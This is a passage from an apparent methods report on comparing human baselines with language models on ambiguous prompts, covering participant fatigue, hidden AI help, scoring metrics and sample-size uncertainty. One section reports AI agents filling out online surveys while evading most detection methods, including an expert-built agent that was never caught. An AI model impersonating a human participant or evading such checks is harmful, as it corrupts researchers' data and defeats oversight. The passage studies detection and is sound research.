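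"Exceptionally fast" means at least three standard deviations below the average. With the times from Webson and colleagues, that limit would be 126.6 − 3 × 93.6, or about −154 seconds, so no one could be fast enough to reject. The limit is negative whenever the standard deviation is more than a third of the average, which is common in short surveys with a few very slow participants. Prolific's advice to participants, *Why was my submission rejected?*, compares fast submissions with the median instead.

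### Fatigue in long sessions

Fatigue is an auxiliary demand that affects people but not models. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, participants answered about 18 questions in 53 minutes, or roughly one every three minutes. The page showed a red border if someone spent more than ten minutes on a question, and a session could last at most an hour. The researchers randomized the question order, which spreads the effect of fatigue across the questions but doesn't remove it from the average.

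For example, if participants' accuracy falls steadily from 90% on the first question to 70% on the twentieth, they average 80% over the whole session but about 88% over the first five questions. A model that starts a new conversation for every question has no such decline, so the length of the session could determine whether people or the model appear more accurate.

Over 20 labelled examples, participants learn more about the rule while their attention fades, so a flat score could hide both changes. Researchers can separate the two by asking equally easy questions with a clear task near the beginning and the end. If people do worse on the later questions, fatigue is a likely cause. The comparison should include only people who finished, because the least patient participants may have quit before the later questions.

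## Participants who answer with the help of AI

A participant stuck on the hiker prompt can ask a chatbot and enter whichever letter it gives. Fatigue and carelessness usually push human scores toward chance, but AI help pushes them toward the score of the model that researchers want to compare people with.

Suppose people score h without help, the model scores m, and a share p of the supposedly human answers come from the model. The study will then record a human score of:

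(1 − p) × h + p × m

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) estimated that 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk answer with the help of AI. Suppose people choose a given interpretation 60% of the time when they answer unaided, while the model and the participants who use AI choose it 90% of the time. The measured human baseline would then be 62.4% on Prolific and 85.1% on MTurk. The measured gap between people and the model is the true gap multiplied by the share of participants who answer without AI, so the true gap of 30 points would shrink to 27.6 points on Prolific and 4.9 on MTurk.

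The formula assumes that assisted answers match those of the model being tested, but a participant may use a different chatbot, word the question differently or reject the chatbot's answer. It also assumes that people who seek help would have scored the same as everyone else without it, which is doubtful if they seek help because they find the prompt hard.

Hidden AI use is less of a problem for a study that finds a difference between people and models. *Just Be Human* (2026), which tries to distinguish people from models by their cognitive biases, gave 914 Prolific participants questions with the same wording as the models' prompts. Any AI answers among the human ones would have made the groups harder to separate, so the reported results, if anything, understate the difference. Hidden AI use is a bigger problem for a study that finds that a model interprets prompts as people do, because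 it could produce the same finding.

### Copying and pasting in a survey about drones

Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025, all with approval rates above 98%. They wrote a survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open questions, and ran it under five conditions.

| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
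| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk | 5 minutes, with copying and pasting blocked | 51 | At least 27.5% |

A single copy or paste is weak evidence that a participant used AI, since 30.7% of participants copied or pasted when the page allowed it. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted at least once for every open question. One person pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT, and deleted those words before submitting.

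The other signal was a question at the end about whether the participant had used AI, with a promise that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On MTurk, 38.8% of participants who could paste freely said yes, and the copy-and-paste rules had flagged most of them. On Prolific, all 150 participants said no, including the five the rules had flagged.

Xu and Malkin had no ground truth, so they couldn't confirm who had used AI. Their rules would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and would wrongly flag someone who wrote every answer in a separate program and pasted it in. The Prolific figure is also imprecise, because 8% of 50 is only four people. Even with perfect detection, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

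For the same reason, the drop from 8% to 0% after the request not to use AI was not statistically significant. Xu and Malkin still recommend asking, because a request might have some effect and makes clear what the researchers expect. However, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, cite an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of participants still used AI after researchers had asked them not to.

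Blocking copy and paste on MTurk led to poor answers. Of the participants who were blocked, 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies, and 13.7% left no record of their keystrokes, perhaps because they had switched off the page's tracking. Xu and Malkin couldn't use their copy-and-paste rules to identify AI use in this group. They estimated it by reading the answers instead, so the 27.5% is hard to compare with the 83.7%. They suspect that blocking would work better on other platforms. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that in the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, about 30% of Prolific participants used AI to summarize a text, and that restricting copy and paste halved that share.

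Xu and Malkin's results also cast doubt on the formula's main assumption. Only 67.4% of the people they flagged got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. The flagged people may have used AI for the open questions and clicked through the rest themselves. If so, their multiple-choice answers would move a baseline toward chance, not toward the model's answers. However, 41 of the 46 flagged people were on MTurk, so the difference may have more to do with the platform than with AI.

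Evidence from Prolific suggests the opposite. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of people's answers with the number of keys they had pressed. In three studies with 928 participants, about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves. These people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, the kind of distortion the formula describes.

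### One submission in a hundred

Most estimates of AI use are each based on a single study, and some researchers chose tasks that invite AI use. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined participants' behavior across many studies. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then checked for conversations that took place during a study. They used an AI model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 88 of 100 submissions.

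Participants used ChatGPT for 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%), and the rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. At that rate, a true human score of 60% would appear as 60.3%. Although 68.4% of the participants had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, 21 people accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

An approval-rate filter won't keep out participants who use AI, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and broke a clear ban on AI in the study's instructions, and researchers had paid for all 60.

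The 1% could be too high for Prolific as a whole, probably because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. It could also be too low, because 76.5% of them also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have. The figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and the rate in an individual study could be far higher. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so a one-minute labelling task is probably at lower risk than an hour of difficult reading, unless a bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to look for help.

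Xu, Dahmani and colleagues let their fact checkers use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Their baseline therefore describes people with access to AI, and people without it might have trailed GPT-5-mini by more. The AmbiBench participants probably had no such help, since Tamkin and colleagues published their results only weeks after ChatGPT came out. Anyone repeating that study now would have to account for participants using AI.

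People can also bring habits from chatbots to a study even if they don't use a chatbot during it. Rilla and colleagues call this "LLM Spillover" and cite evidence that people's spoken language has changed since ChatGPT appeared. Someone who writes prompts every day may read the hiker prompt differently from someone who never has. No safeguard can remove this influence, and researchers who want to describe people as they are today may not want to remove it. Researchers can ask how often participants use AI and include the answers in their description of the group.

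### Software that takes the whole survey

A person who consults a chatbot still reads the page and decides what to submit. Once started, an AI agent can open the survey, read it and fill it in by itself, so no human reads the prompt. Political scientist Sean Westwood found in a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that agents can complete online surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

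Critics replied that this doesn't show that agents are common. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a platform like Prolific also needs an account that passes identity checks and builds up a believable history. Andrew Gordon, a co-author, works for Prolific.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents directly in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions from 10 platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of AI agents, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

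Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check it, because the company hasn't given them access to its detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study, that two of the authors work there and that a third used to advise the company. Westwood had turned down an invitation to collaborate.

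Gordon's confidence in the tool is based on a test in which it caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and cleared all the human ones. Even with no misses in 125 surveys, the true miss rate for those agents could be about 2.4%. A bigger uncertainty is how well the tool would detect agents that work differently, since the test covered only five, one of which Prolific had built itself to avoid detection.

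Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check, with open data, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests and kept the five that caught commercial AI agents but rarely flagged people who took the survey in person.

| Source of participants | People | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
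| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Like Gordon and colleagues, they found by far the most suspicious responses on MTurk. The 6% rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person, and it may include people who pasted text or looked up answers. These results are consistent with very few agents on Prolific but can't confirm a figure as low as 1%.

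Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that would escape detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed. One whose designer knew every test was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per run and the survey paid only $1. That financial deterrent will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

Many AI agents will stop if a survey includes a request not to use AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told agents from three companies to fill out their drone survey. The agents completed the ordinary version in 38 of 90 attempts, but the version with the request in only 7 of 90. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Across all versions, agents completed 63 surveys and admitted using AI in 61 of them. The closing question about AI use, which was useless for people on Prolific, therefore worked well for agents, although someone could still instruct an agent to lie.

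### Careless people and the choice of platform

Gordon and colleagues consider the quality of the human answers a bigger problem than agents or AI help. Platforms that recruit and manage their own participants did better on nearly all measures than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that combine several sources. These differences were several times larger than the effects of agents or AI help.

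The cheapest participants also ended up costing more per good response. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) reports that, under a strict quality threshold, each good response cost $8.26 on platforms with their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces. Bradley is Prolific's chief executive, and the finding favors Prolific's kind of platform, so it deserves the same caution as the figures on agents.

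Careless answers can hide the effect of AI answers. In a test with two options, guessing scores 50% on average. If the true human score is 60% and the model's is 90%, replacing 10% of the human answers with guesses lowers the result by one point, and replacing another 3.3% with the model's answers raises it by one point. The study would still report 60%, although more than an eighth of its answers would be guesses or the model's.

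People who misstate where they live are a particular problem for ambiguous prompts. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the platform CloudResearch, studied MTurk workers with a record of poor data. When they were shown pictures of things such as an eggplant, 96% of them used the Indian English name, such as "brinjal", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Video interviews confirmed that such workers were people, not bots. If a researcher took them for Americans, a baseline for how Americans read "sales on 3/4" would include many people who put the day before the month.

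### When the answer is a single letter

Most methods of detecting AI help depend on text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers reported seeing AI-generated ones, and the sign they mentioned most often was writing style. An AmbiBench answer is just an X or a Y, so there is no style to judge and nothing to paste. The participant presses one key whether they or a chatbot chose the answer.

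Gordon (2026) explains in *Authenticity checks* that one of Prolific's tools looks for AI help only in free-text answers, while the other covers every type of question but looks only for agents. Neither covers a person who asks a chatbot about the hiker prompt and types the letter. This kind of assistance is common. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed range.

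The survey page can still record whether someone copies the prompt or switches to another tab. Frequent tab switching matched Xu and Malkin's other signals for 79.9% of participants, only three percentage points more than assuming that nobody used AI. Response times are no more reliable. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had taken unusual response times on Prolific as a possible sign of bots, but Chetverikov (2026) disputed this in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that such patterns can't establish that bots were present, though they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

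Excluding answers that match a chatbot's would make a human baseline circular, because removing the people who agree with the model guarantees that the remaining ones disagree with it. Xu and Malkin suggest a similar filter as a future method for surveys with written answers.

Researchers can ask participants not to use AI with any answer format. But if the request emphasizes AI, participants may guess that the prompt was written for a model and read it accordingly. A plain request for the participant's own answer makes this guess less likely.

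Researchers can also add a short open question after the prompt to get some text to examine. Xu and Malkin asked, "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the people they had flagged, 80.4% described it as a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". But a suspicious reply doesn't prove that the letter came from a chatbot, because many people use AI for only part of a study. Sehgal and colleagues found that 40% of assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT.

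The most reliable safeguard is to test a second group under supervision, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles on paper. But with small groups, this comparison can detect only heavy AI use. When 100 people online and 100 supervised people answer the same prompt, their scores can easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. If people would score 60% without AI and the model scores 90%, AI would have to supply about 45% of the online answers to cause a difference that large.

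Researchers who can't rule out AI help can at least calculate how much it would matter. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, recommends analyses of this kind. Rearranging the formula gives the score of unaided people:

h = (observed score − p × m) / (1 − p)

If people appear to score 80% and the model scores 90%, the corrected human score is 79.9% when 1% of the answers come from the model, 79.0% when 9% do and 75.7% when 30% do. The correction becomes unreliable when this share is large. At 83.7%, it multiplies any error in the observed score by about six. It also requires a realistic estimate of the share, and the published estimates come from written answers or from averages over many kinds of study, not from prompts that ask for a single letter.

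## Scoring answers when more than one reading is reasonable

Suppose 30 people answer the hiker prompt, and 18 go by the location while 12 go by whether the sentence mentions an animal. A researcher then gives a model the same prompt 100 times, and it goes by the location 95 times. The model's most common reading is the same as people's, but the model is much more consistent, so how humanlike it looks depends on the scoring method.

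Whichever score the researcher uses, they should tally answers by the reading each one indicates rather than by its letter. If half the prompts swap which reading is labeled X and which is labeled Y, a habit of answering X adds equally to both tallies, so the researcher won't mistake it for a preference for one reading.

### Three scores for the same answers

The first score is accuracy on the intended task, which Tamkin and colleagues used for AmbiBench. People score 60% and the model 95% if the author meant the location, but 40% and 5% if the author meant the animal. The same answers can therefore make the model look much better or much worse than people. This score is most informative when the prompt contains enough information to identify the task, as it does after several labelled examples.

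Agreement with the majority is the share of answers that match the most common human answer. Here the model scores 95% and people score 60%, and a model that always went by the location would score 100%. The score therefore rewards a model for being more uniform than people. Comparing answers in pairs has the same flaw. If people in general split 60–40, two people chosen at random agree this often:

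0.60² + 0.40² = 52%

The model agrees with a randomly chosen person more often than that:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59%

Majority agreement works better when people are nearly unanimous. If 29 of the 30 had gone by the location, a model that went by the animal would probably have missed something that people find obvious.

The third score compares the full distributions of answers. The simplest measure is the total variation distance:

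TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

P(i) is the share of people who give answer i, and Q(i) is the model's share. The sum runs over all possible answers, so replies such as "both" can have a category of their own. In the example, the distance is:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.95| + |0.40 − 0.05|) = 0.35

A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means people and the model never give the same answer. At 0.35, 35 of the model's 100 answers would have to change to match the human split.

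When there are several prompts, researchers should calculate the distance for each prompt and then average the distances. If every person answers based on the location in one prompt and the animal in another, and the model does the reverse, the pooled answers split 50–50 for both people and the model. The distance between the pooled answers is then 0, even though people and the model disagree completely on each prompt.

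Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, without comparing them with anything:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i)

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. It is 0.97 bits for the people and 0.29 bits for the model. But a model that went by the animal 60% of the time would also have an entropy of 0.97 bits, despite preferring the opposite reading from the people. Entropy is therefore a useful addition to the distance but can't replace it.

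Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, asked 60 people on Prolific and 14 models which of two equally long events felt longer. In one example, a character spends the evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. For questions of this type, people said the empty time felt longer to the character 70% of the time, and models said so 84% of the time on average. Across all conditions, models chose the answer predicted by psychology 17 percentage points more often than people did. Wherever people showed an effect, models leaned the same way, so comparing only the majority answers would have missed this difference.

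Careless answers could explain part of this gap, as Bao and Srikumar acknowledge. But if people really preferred the empty evening 84% of the time, about 41% of their answers would have to be random guesses to bring the figure down to 70%.

### The best score a model could reach

When people disagree, no model can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with human data that any predictor could reach given that disagreement. In the example, a predictor that has only the prompt does best by always answering "location", which is right for 60% of people. The model's expected score is 59%, or 98% of the ceiling, even though its distribution is 0.35 away from the human one. A score close to the ceiling therefore shows that the model's most frequent answer is also the most common human one, but it doesn't show that the model's answers vary the way people's do.

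Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling from a small group. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes a method for choices between two sentences, with ten people per set of questions. The method predicts each person's choice from the majority of the other nine for a lower bound, and from the majority of all ten for an upper bound.

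The lower bound falls to 0% when a prompt divides people evenly between two readings. If five people choose each reading, removing any one of them leaves a 5–4 majority for the other reading, so the prediction is wrong every time. The upper bound for that prompt is 50%. This has little effect when most prompts have a clear favorite, but it could badly distort the results of a test made up of ambiguous prompts.

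For ratings on a scale, researchers often correlate the model's ratings with the average human rating of each item. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this ceiling:

ceiling = √ICC(1,n), where ICC(1,n) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

The intraclass correlation, ICC(1,n), is the reliability of an average of n ratings. MS_B measures how much average ratings differ between items, and MS_W measures how much people differ over the same item. If MS_B is 5 and MS_W is 1, the reliability is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.89, which means that even a model that predicted the true average for every item would correlate only 0.89 with the ratings collected.

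More ratings raise the ceiling. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in images, the ceiling was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The number of raters needed also depends on whether they see the items in context. To reach a reliability of 0.90, *SCRIBE* would have needed about 14 raters per item out of context, but 25 to 29 in context.

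A typical person scores below this ceiling because one person's ratings include quirks that disappear in an average. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) therefore reports two reference points for models: the average correlation between each person and everyone else, and √ICC(1,n). Passing only the first is a fairly modest achievement, since it means the model predicts the group average better than a typical person does.

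Some studies, including *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), call the first figure an upper bound, though that paper warns that it is an estimate that models may exceed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a safer procedure, which uses half of each item's annotators to estimate the ceiling and the other half to score the model, so that the two figures don't share chance errors. Under this procedure, a model score that is still clearly above the ceiling is a warning that the ceiling is too low, test answers have leaked or the conditions didn't match, and researchers can't conclude from it that the model is superhuman.

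### A hundred samples are not a hundred people

The model's 95 out of 100 estimates the probability that this model goes by the location with this prompt and these settings. A researcher who can look up the model's probabilities for X and Y doesn't need the samples. The human figure of 60% is harder to interpret, because with only one answer per person, researchers can't tell whether 60% of people always go by the location or everyone goes by it 60% of the time.

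The total variation distance therefore compares a model's randomness with a mixture of disagreement between people and indecision within each person. This is reasonable for testing whether the model's answers could stand in for a group's, but less suitable for judging whether the model resembles an individual, who might give the same answer 100 times if asked repeatedly.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, changes the model's distribution without any change to the model. If p(i) is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

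p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

If X and Y are the only possible tokens and the 95% was measured at a temperature of 1, the example changes as follows:

| Temperature | Share of answers by location | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 0.21 |
| 7.3 | 60% | 0.00 |

A temperature of 7.3 would match people perfectly on this prompt, but only because the researcher chose it for that purpose. It would also ruin the output of a real model, which has many thousands of other tokens to choose from. A token that was a million times less likely than the top answer would become only about seven times less likely. No temperature can reverse a preference, so a model that favored the animal would never go by the location more than half the time. If a model reasons before answering, temperature also affects the reasoning,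 and the formula no longer predicts the final split.

Changing the layout, the order of the examples or the phrasing of the instruction can show whether the preference holds across versions of the prompt or depends on one of them. Bao and Srikumar found that the order of the two stories affected some models' choices, so they averaged the results for both orders.

However, averaging can create a false match. Suppose the model goes by the location 95% of the time with the arrow layout and 35% of the time with the question-and-answer layout. Its average is 65%, only 0.05 from the human share, although the distances for the two layouts are 0.35 and 0.25. Researchers should report each wording separately. If they can afford it, they should also show every wording to people, so that they aren't comparing a model's responses to several prompts with people's responses to one.

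### What small groups can show

The 18–12 split is uncertain. With 30 people, the 95% interval for the share who go by the location runs from about 42% to 75%. If we take the model's share as exactly 95%, the true distance could be from 0.20 to 0.53. The interval also includes values below 50%, so most people in general might go by the animal instead. If people were evenly divided, a group of 30 would still split at least as unevenly as 18–12 about 36% of the time.

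Recruiting more people narrows the interval, but slowly. For a share near 60%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 people, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

Two groups of people will also differ by chance. If everyone comes from a population that splits 60–40, two groups of 30 will be about 0.10 apart on average, and about one pair in twenty will be more than 0.25 apart. A distance of 0.35 between people and a model is therefore larger than chance would normally produce, but a distance of 0.10 would be little evidence of a real difference. Researchers can measure how far apart human groups are directly by recruiting a second group.

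AmbiBench's groups were much smaller, at about eight people per feature when the instruction hid the feature. When all n people in a group answer correctly, the exact 95% lower bound on the true rate is:

0.025^(1/n)

If all eight people answer correctly, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 63%. The perfect human score on negation could therefore come from a population in which more than a third of people would get it wrong. The score is unlikely to be pure luck, though, because if everyone guessed, the chance that at least one of six groups of eight would score 100% is about 2%.

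The groups with a clear instruction were smaller still. Five correct answers out of five have a lower bound of 48%, and six out of six have one of 54%. Taken separately, these perfect scores barely rule out guessing. But people scored perfectly on five of the six features. Pooled, that would be about 27 people without a mistake, which has a lower bound of 87%. The results are therefore good evidence that people can follow these instructions in general, but weak evidence about any single feature.

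The 20-example experiment produced more answers, but they weren't independent. If each person gives m answers, and r is the correlation between answers from the same person, the total has to be divided by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

For each feature, 16 people gave 20 answers each, for a total of 320. Tamkin and colleagues do not report r, the correlation between answers from the same person. If it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 320 answers would give as much information as about 67 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points instead of 5. Asking the same 16 people more questions would soon add little, because their answers could never provide more than the equivalent of 16 / 0.2 = 80 independent ones.

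Repeated answers can still be good value. At the same correlation, 720 answers from 36 people give as much information as 150 independent ones. At the earlier prices, they would cost about $93, or 62 cents per equivalent independent answer, compared with $1.25 for a new person.

Sentences from one template also resemble each other, so 720 prompts from AmbiBench's three templates are not 720 separate tests of how a model handles ambiguity. Bao and Srikumar make the same point about their 6,684 pairs of stories, which came from 115 templates.

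### How models and people rate uncertain inferences

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected enough answers per question to compare full distributions. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, contains 210 items that each pair a situation with a possible effect, such as a drought with crops perishing or a drought with water becoming contaminated. Readers rate the likelihood of the effect from 0 to 100. The task and the sentences are easy to understand, so the uncertainty is about what happened next.

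Kamath and colleagues took 105 questions from COPA, an older test in which readers choose the more plausible of two outcomes, and turned each outcome into a separate item. They recruited 328 native English speakers in the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada through Prolific and paid them an average of $15 an hour. Participants practiced on five examples with feedback, then rated up to 30 items on a slider. A guide explained the scale, on which 66–84, for example, meant "likely". After the researchers removed people who failed more than one of five attention checks, each item had 25 to 30 ratings.

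A second group of 30 people rated 30 of the items, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. A third group saw wording closer to the models' prompt, and the correlation was 0.97. The distributions also did not differ significantly, so small changes in wording had little effect on people's ratings.

People agreed most about effects that were very likely or very unlikely. They never closely agreed that an effect was moderately likely. They also took somewhat longer over items that divided them, which suggests that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. The ratings for every item were consistent with a single peak, so people seemed to differ by degree rather than split into two camps, as they might over the hiker prompt. But with fewer than 30 ratings per item, the statistical test could miss a small second camp.

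The researchers tested eight reasoning models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model got the same guide to the scale and rated every item 30 times at its default temperature.

Total variation distance suits a 0–100 scale poorly, because it treats ratings of 70 and 71 as just as different as 70 and 10. Kamath and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are. For two sets of n ratings, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is:

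W = (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|

If three people answer 40, 60 and 80 and a model answers 70 three times, the distance between the two sets of answers is (30 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 16.7 points. The averages, 60 and 70, are only 10 points apart.

Models' ratings were closest to people's on the very likely and very unlikely effects, and furthest from them on effects in the middle of the scale. Models rarely gave middle ratings, although GPT-5 gave more of them than the others. The second human group was about equally close to the first across the whole scale, so the middle items were not simply harder to match.

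The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3 Pro's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human ratings on all 210 items, and the other models almost never varied more than people did. This was true even though the participants had practiced with feedback, which should have made them use the scale more similarly.

The researchers then tried to increase the variety on a subset of 30 items:

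- Higher temperatures spread the ratings out and brought some models closer to people, but many responses turned into endless random tokens before the spread reached the human level.
- Giving the model a different persona for each answer, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit, had little effect.
- More reasoning never changed a model's median rating significantly.

Pooling all eight models' answers worked better, probably because the models differ from each other in ways that repeated samples of one model do not. The pooled answers were still further from the human ratings than the second human group was.

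The models' written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their ratings. Of the 100 reasoning texts that the researchers read, 90 mentioned other possible outcomes, such as a flat tire going to a repair shop instead of getting pumped up. Most models also wrote more about the items that divided people. In a trial, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even more extreme results, usually repeating the same rating all 30 times. Kamath and colleagues left this trial out of the main results because the model mostly answered without visible reasoning.

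### Scores for ambiguous words

Two other studies test ambiguous inputs rather than ambiguous tasks. They show how much results depend on the scoring rule, but they can't show how a model would choose between two tasks.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* measures accuracy against an answer key. Hartmann labelled "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "any expert") or singular, and left out comments that remained fully ambiguous. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%. The majority vote of the students and self-declared experts scored 86.2%, the more accurate half of them averaged 78.5%, and the best person scored 95.7%. Depending on the human figure used, the model is 8 points ahead (majority vote), 16 points ahead (more accurate half) or 1 point behind (best person). The last comparison is the weakest, because that person was the best of 73 and labelled only about 48 comments, so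 the 95% interval for the score runs from roughly 86% to 99%.

The gap also depends on the mix of questions. The comments contained similar numbers of the three types, but plural "they" is far more common in ordinary writing, and the model made no mistakes on it. When Hartmann reweighted the results to match ordinary writing, the model scored 98.6% and the selected people 92.3%, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to about 6.

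Some human answers marked wrong were reasonable readings. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants labelled them generic, perhaps because the instructions also described generic statements as applying to all members of a group. Accepting "generic" for the three affected comments raised the selected people's average to 79.7%. Hartmann revised the categories for future work.

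Gehring and Roth (2025), in *AmbiStory*, used ratings instead of an answer key. Their dataset contains 1,899 short stories, each with an ambiguous word, such as "shots" in "She took three shots that day." At least five people on Prolific rated the plausibility of each meaning from 1 to 5. In one version of this story, everyone gave the meaning "a small drink of liquor" a 3, while five models gave it ratings from 2 to 4.

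A model's rating counted as accurate if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one. This rule is lenient enough that answering 4 every time scored 55.8%. Gehring and Roth also measured the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human averages.

| | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 75.5% | 0.756 |
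| DeepSeek-V3, four examples | 81.6% | 0.767 |
| "Human upper bound" | 89.2% | 0.834 |

The upper bound is the average result of the best-scoring person in each group, not a true noise ceiling. Islam and Erana (2026), in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, exceeded it by averaging the ratings of ten models, each with three prompts. The average reached 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.85, compared with 86% and 0.78 for GPT-5 mini, the best single model in their development tests. An average of 30 ratings has an advantage over one person's ratings when the target is also an average, so a fairer comparison would be with the average of several other people's ratings.

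These scores understate how much the overall distributions differed. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 2 or a 4 in 99% of cases. The total variation distance between its ratings and the rounded human averages was 0.53, and training on the dataset reduced it to 0.22. Both distances are calculated over all the stories together, so they don't show whether the model's ratings matched the human averages on individual stories.

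Averages can also misrepresent people's ratings. Only 15% of individual ratings were a 3, but 24% of the averages for the test stories rounded to 3. Islam and Erana found that in 17–18% of cases, one person had given a meaning a 1 and another had given it a 5. In their example, five people answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, which average to 3. A model that answers 3 is counted as accurate although nobody chose that rating, and a model that answers 1 is counted as wrong although two of the five people chose it.

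## What a difference between people and models can show

When people score higher than a model, the model may have misread the request, but the gap may also come from the choice of test items, the scoring rule or the participants. Dai and colleagues' study of vague requests is a good one to examine closely because they ran follow-up tests to find out where their gap came from. Their participants could also ask questions, unlike the readers of AmbiBench's prompts.

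### The simulated shopper

Fifty people on Prolific each acted as a shopping assistant. They had up to 15 turns to question a shopper, and then ranked 15 products by how likely the shopper was to want them. One was the right product, and the other 14 came from an Amazon search for similar items. Fourteen models did the same task, with a prompt to ask one short question at a time until they were confident. The models ranked the products in a separate conversation, so the list couldn't influence their questions.

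A language model played the shopper. It started from a short statement of what the shopper wanted and was told to answer in a sentence or two, volunteer nothing and invent no details beyond the statement. After each exchange, a second prompt, the "intent evolver", rewrote the statement. This prompt included the real product, but the rewrite could add only details that the conversation had plausibly brought up. The shopper's wishes therefore became clearer only when the question was good.

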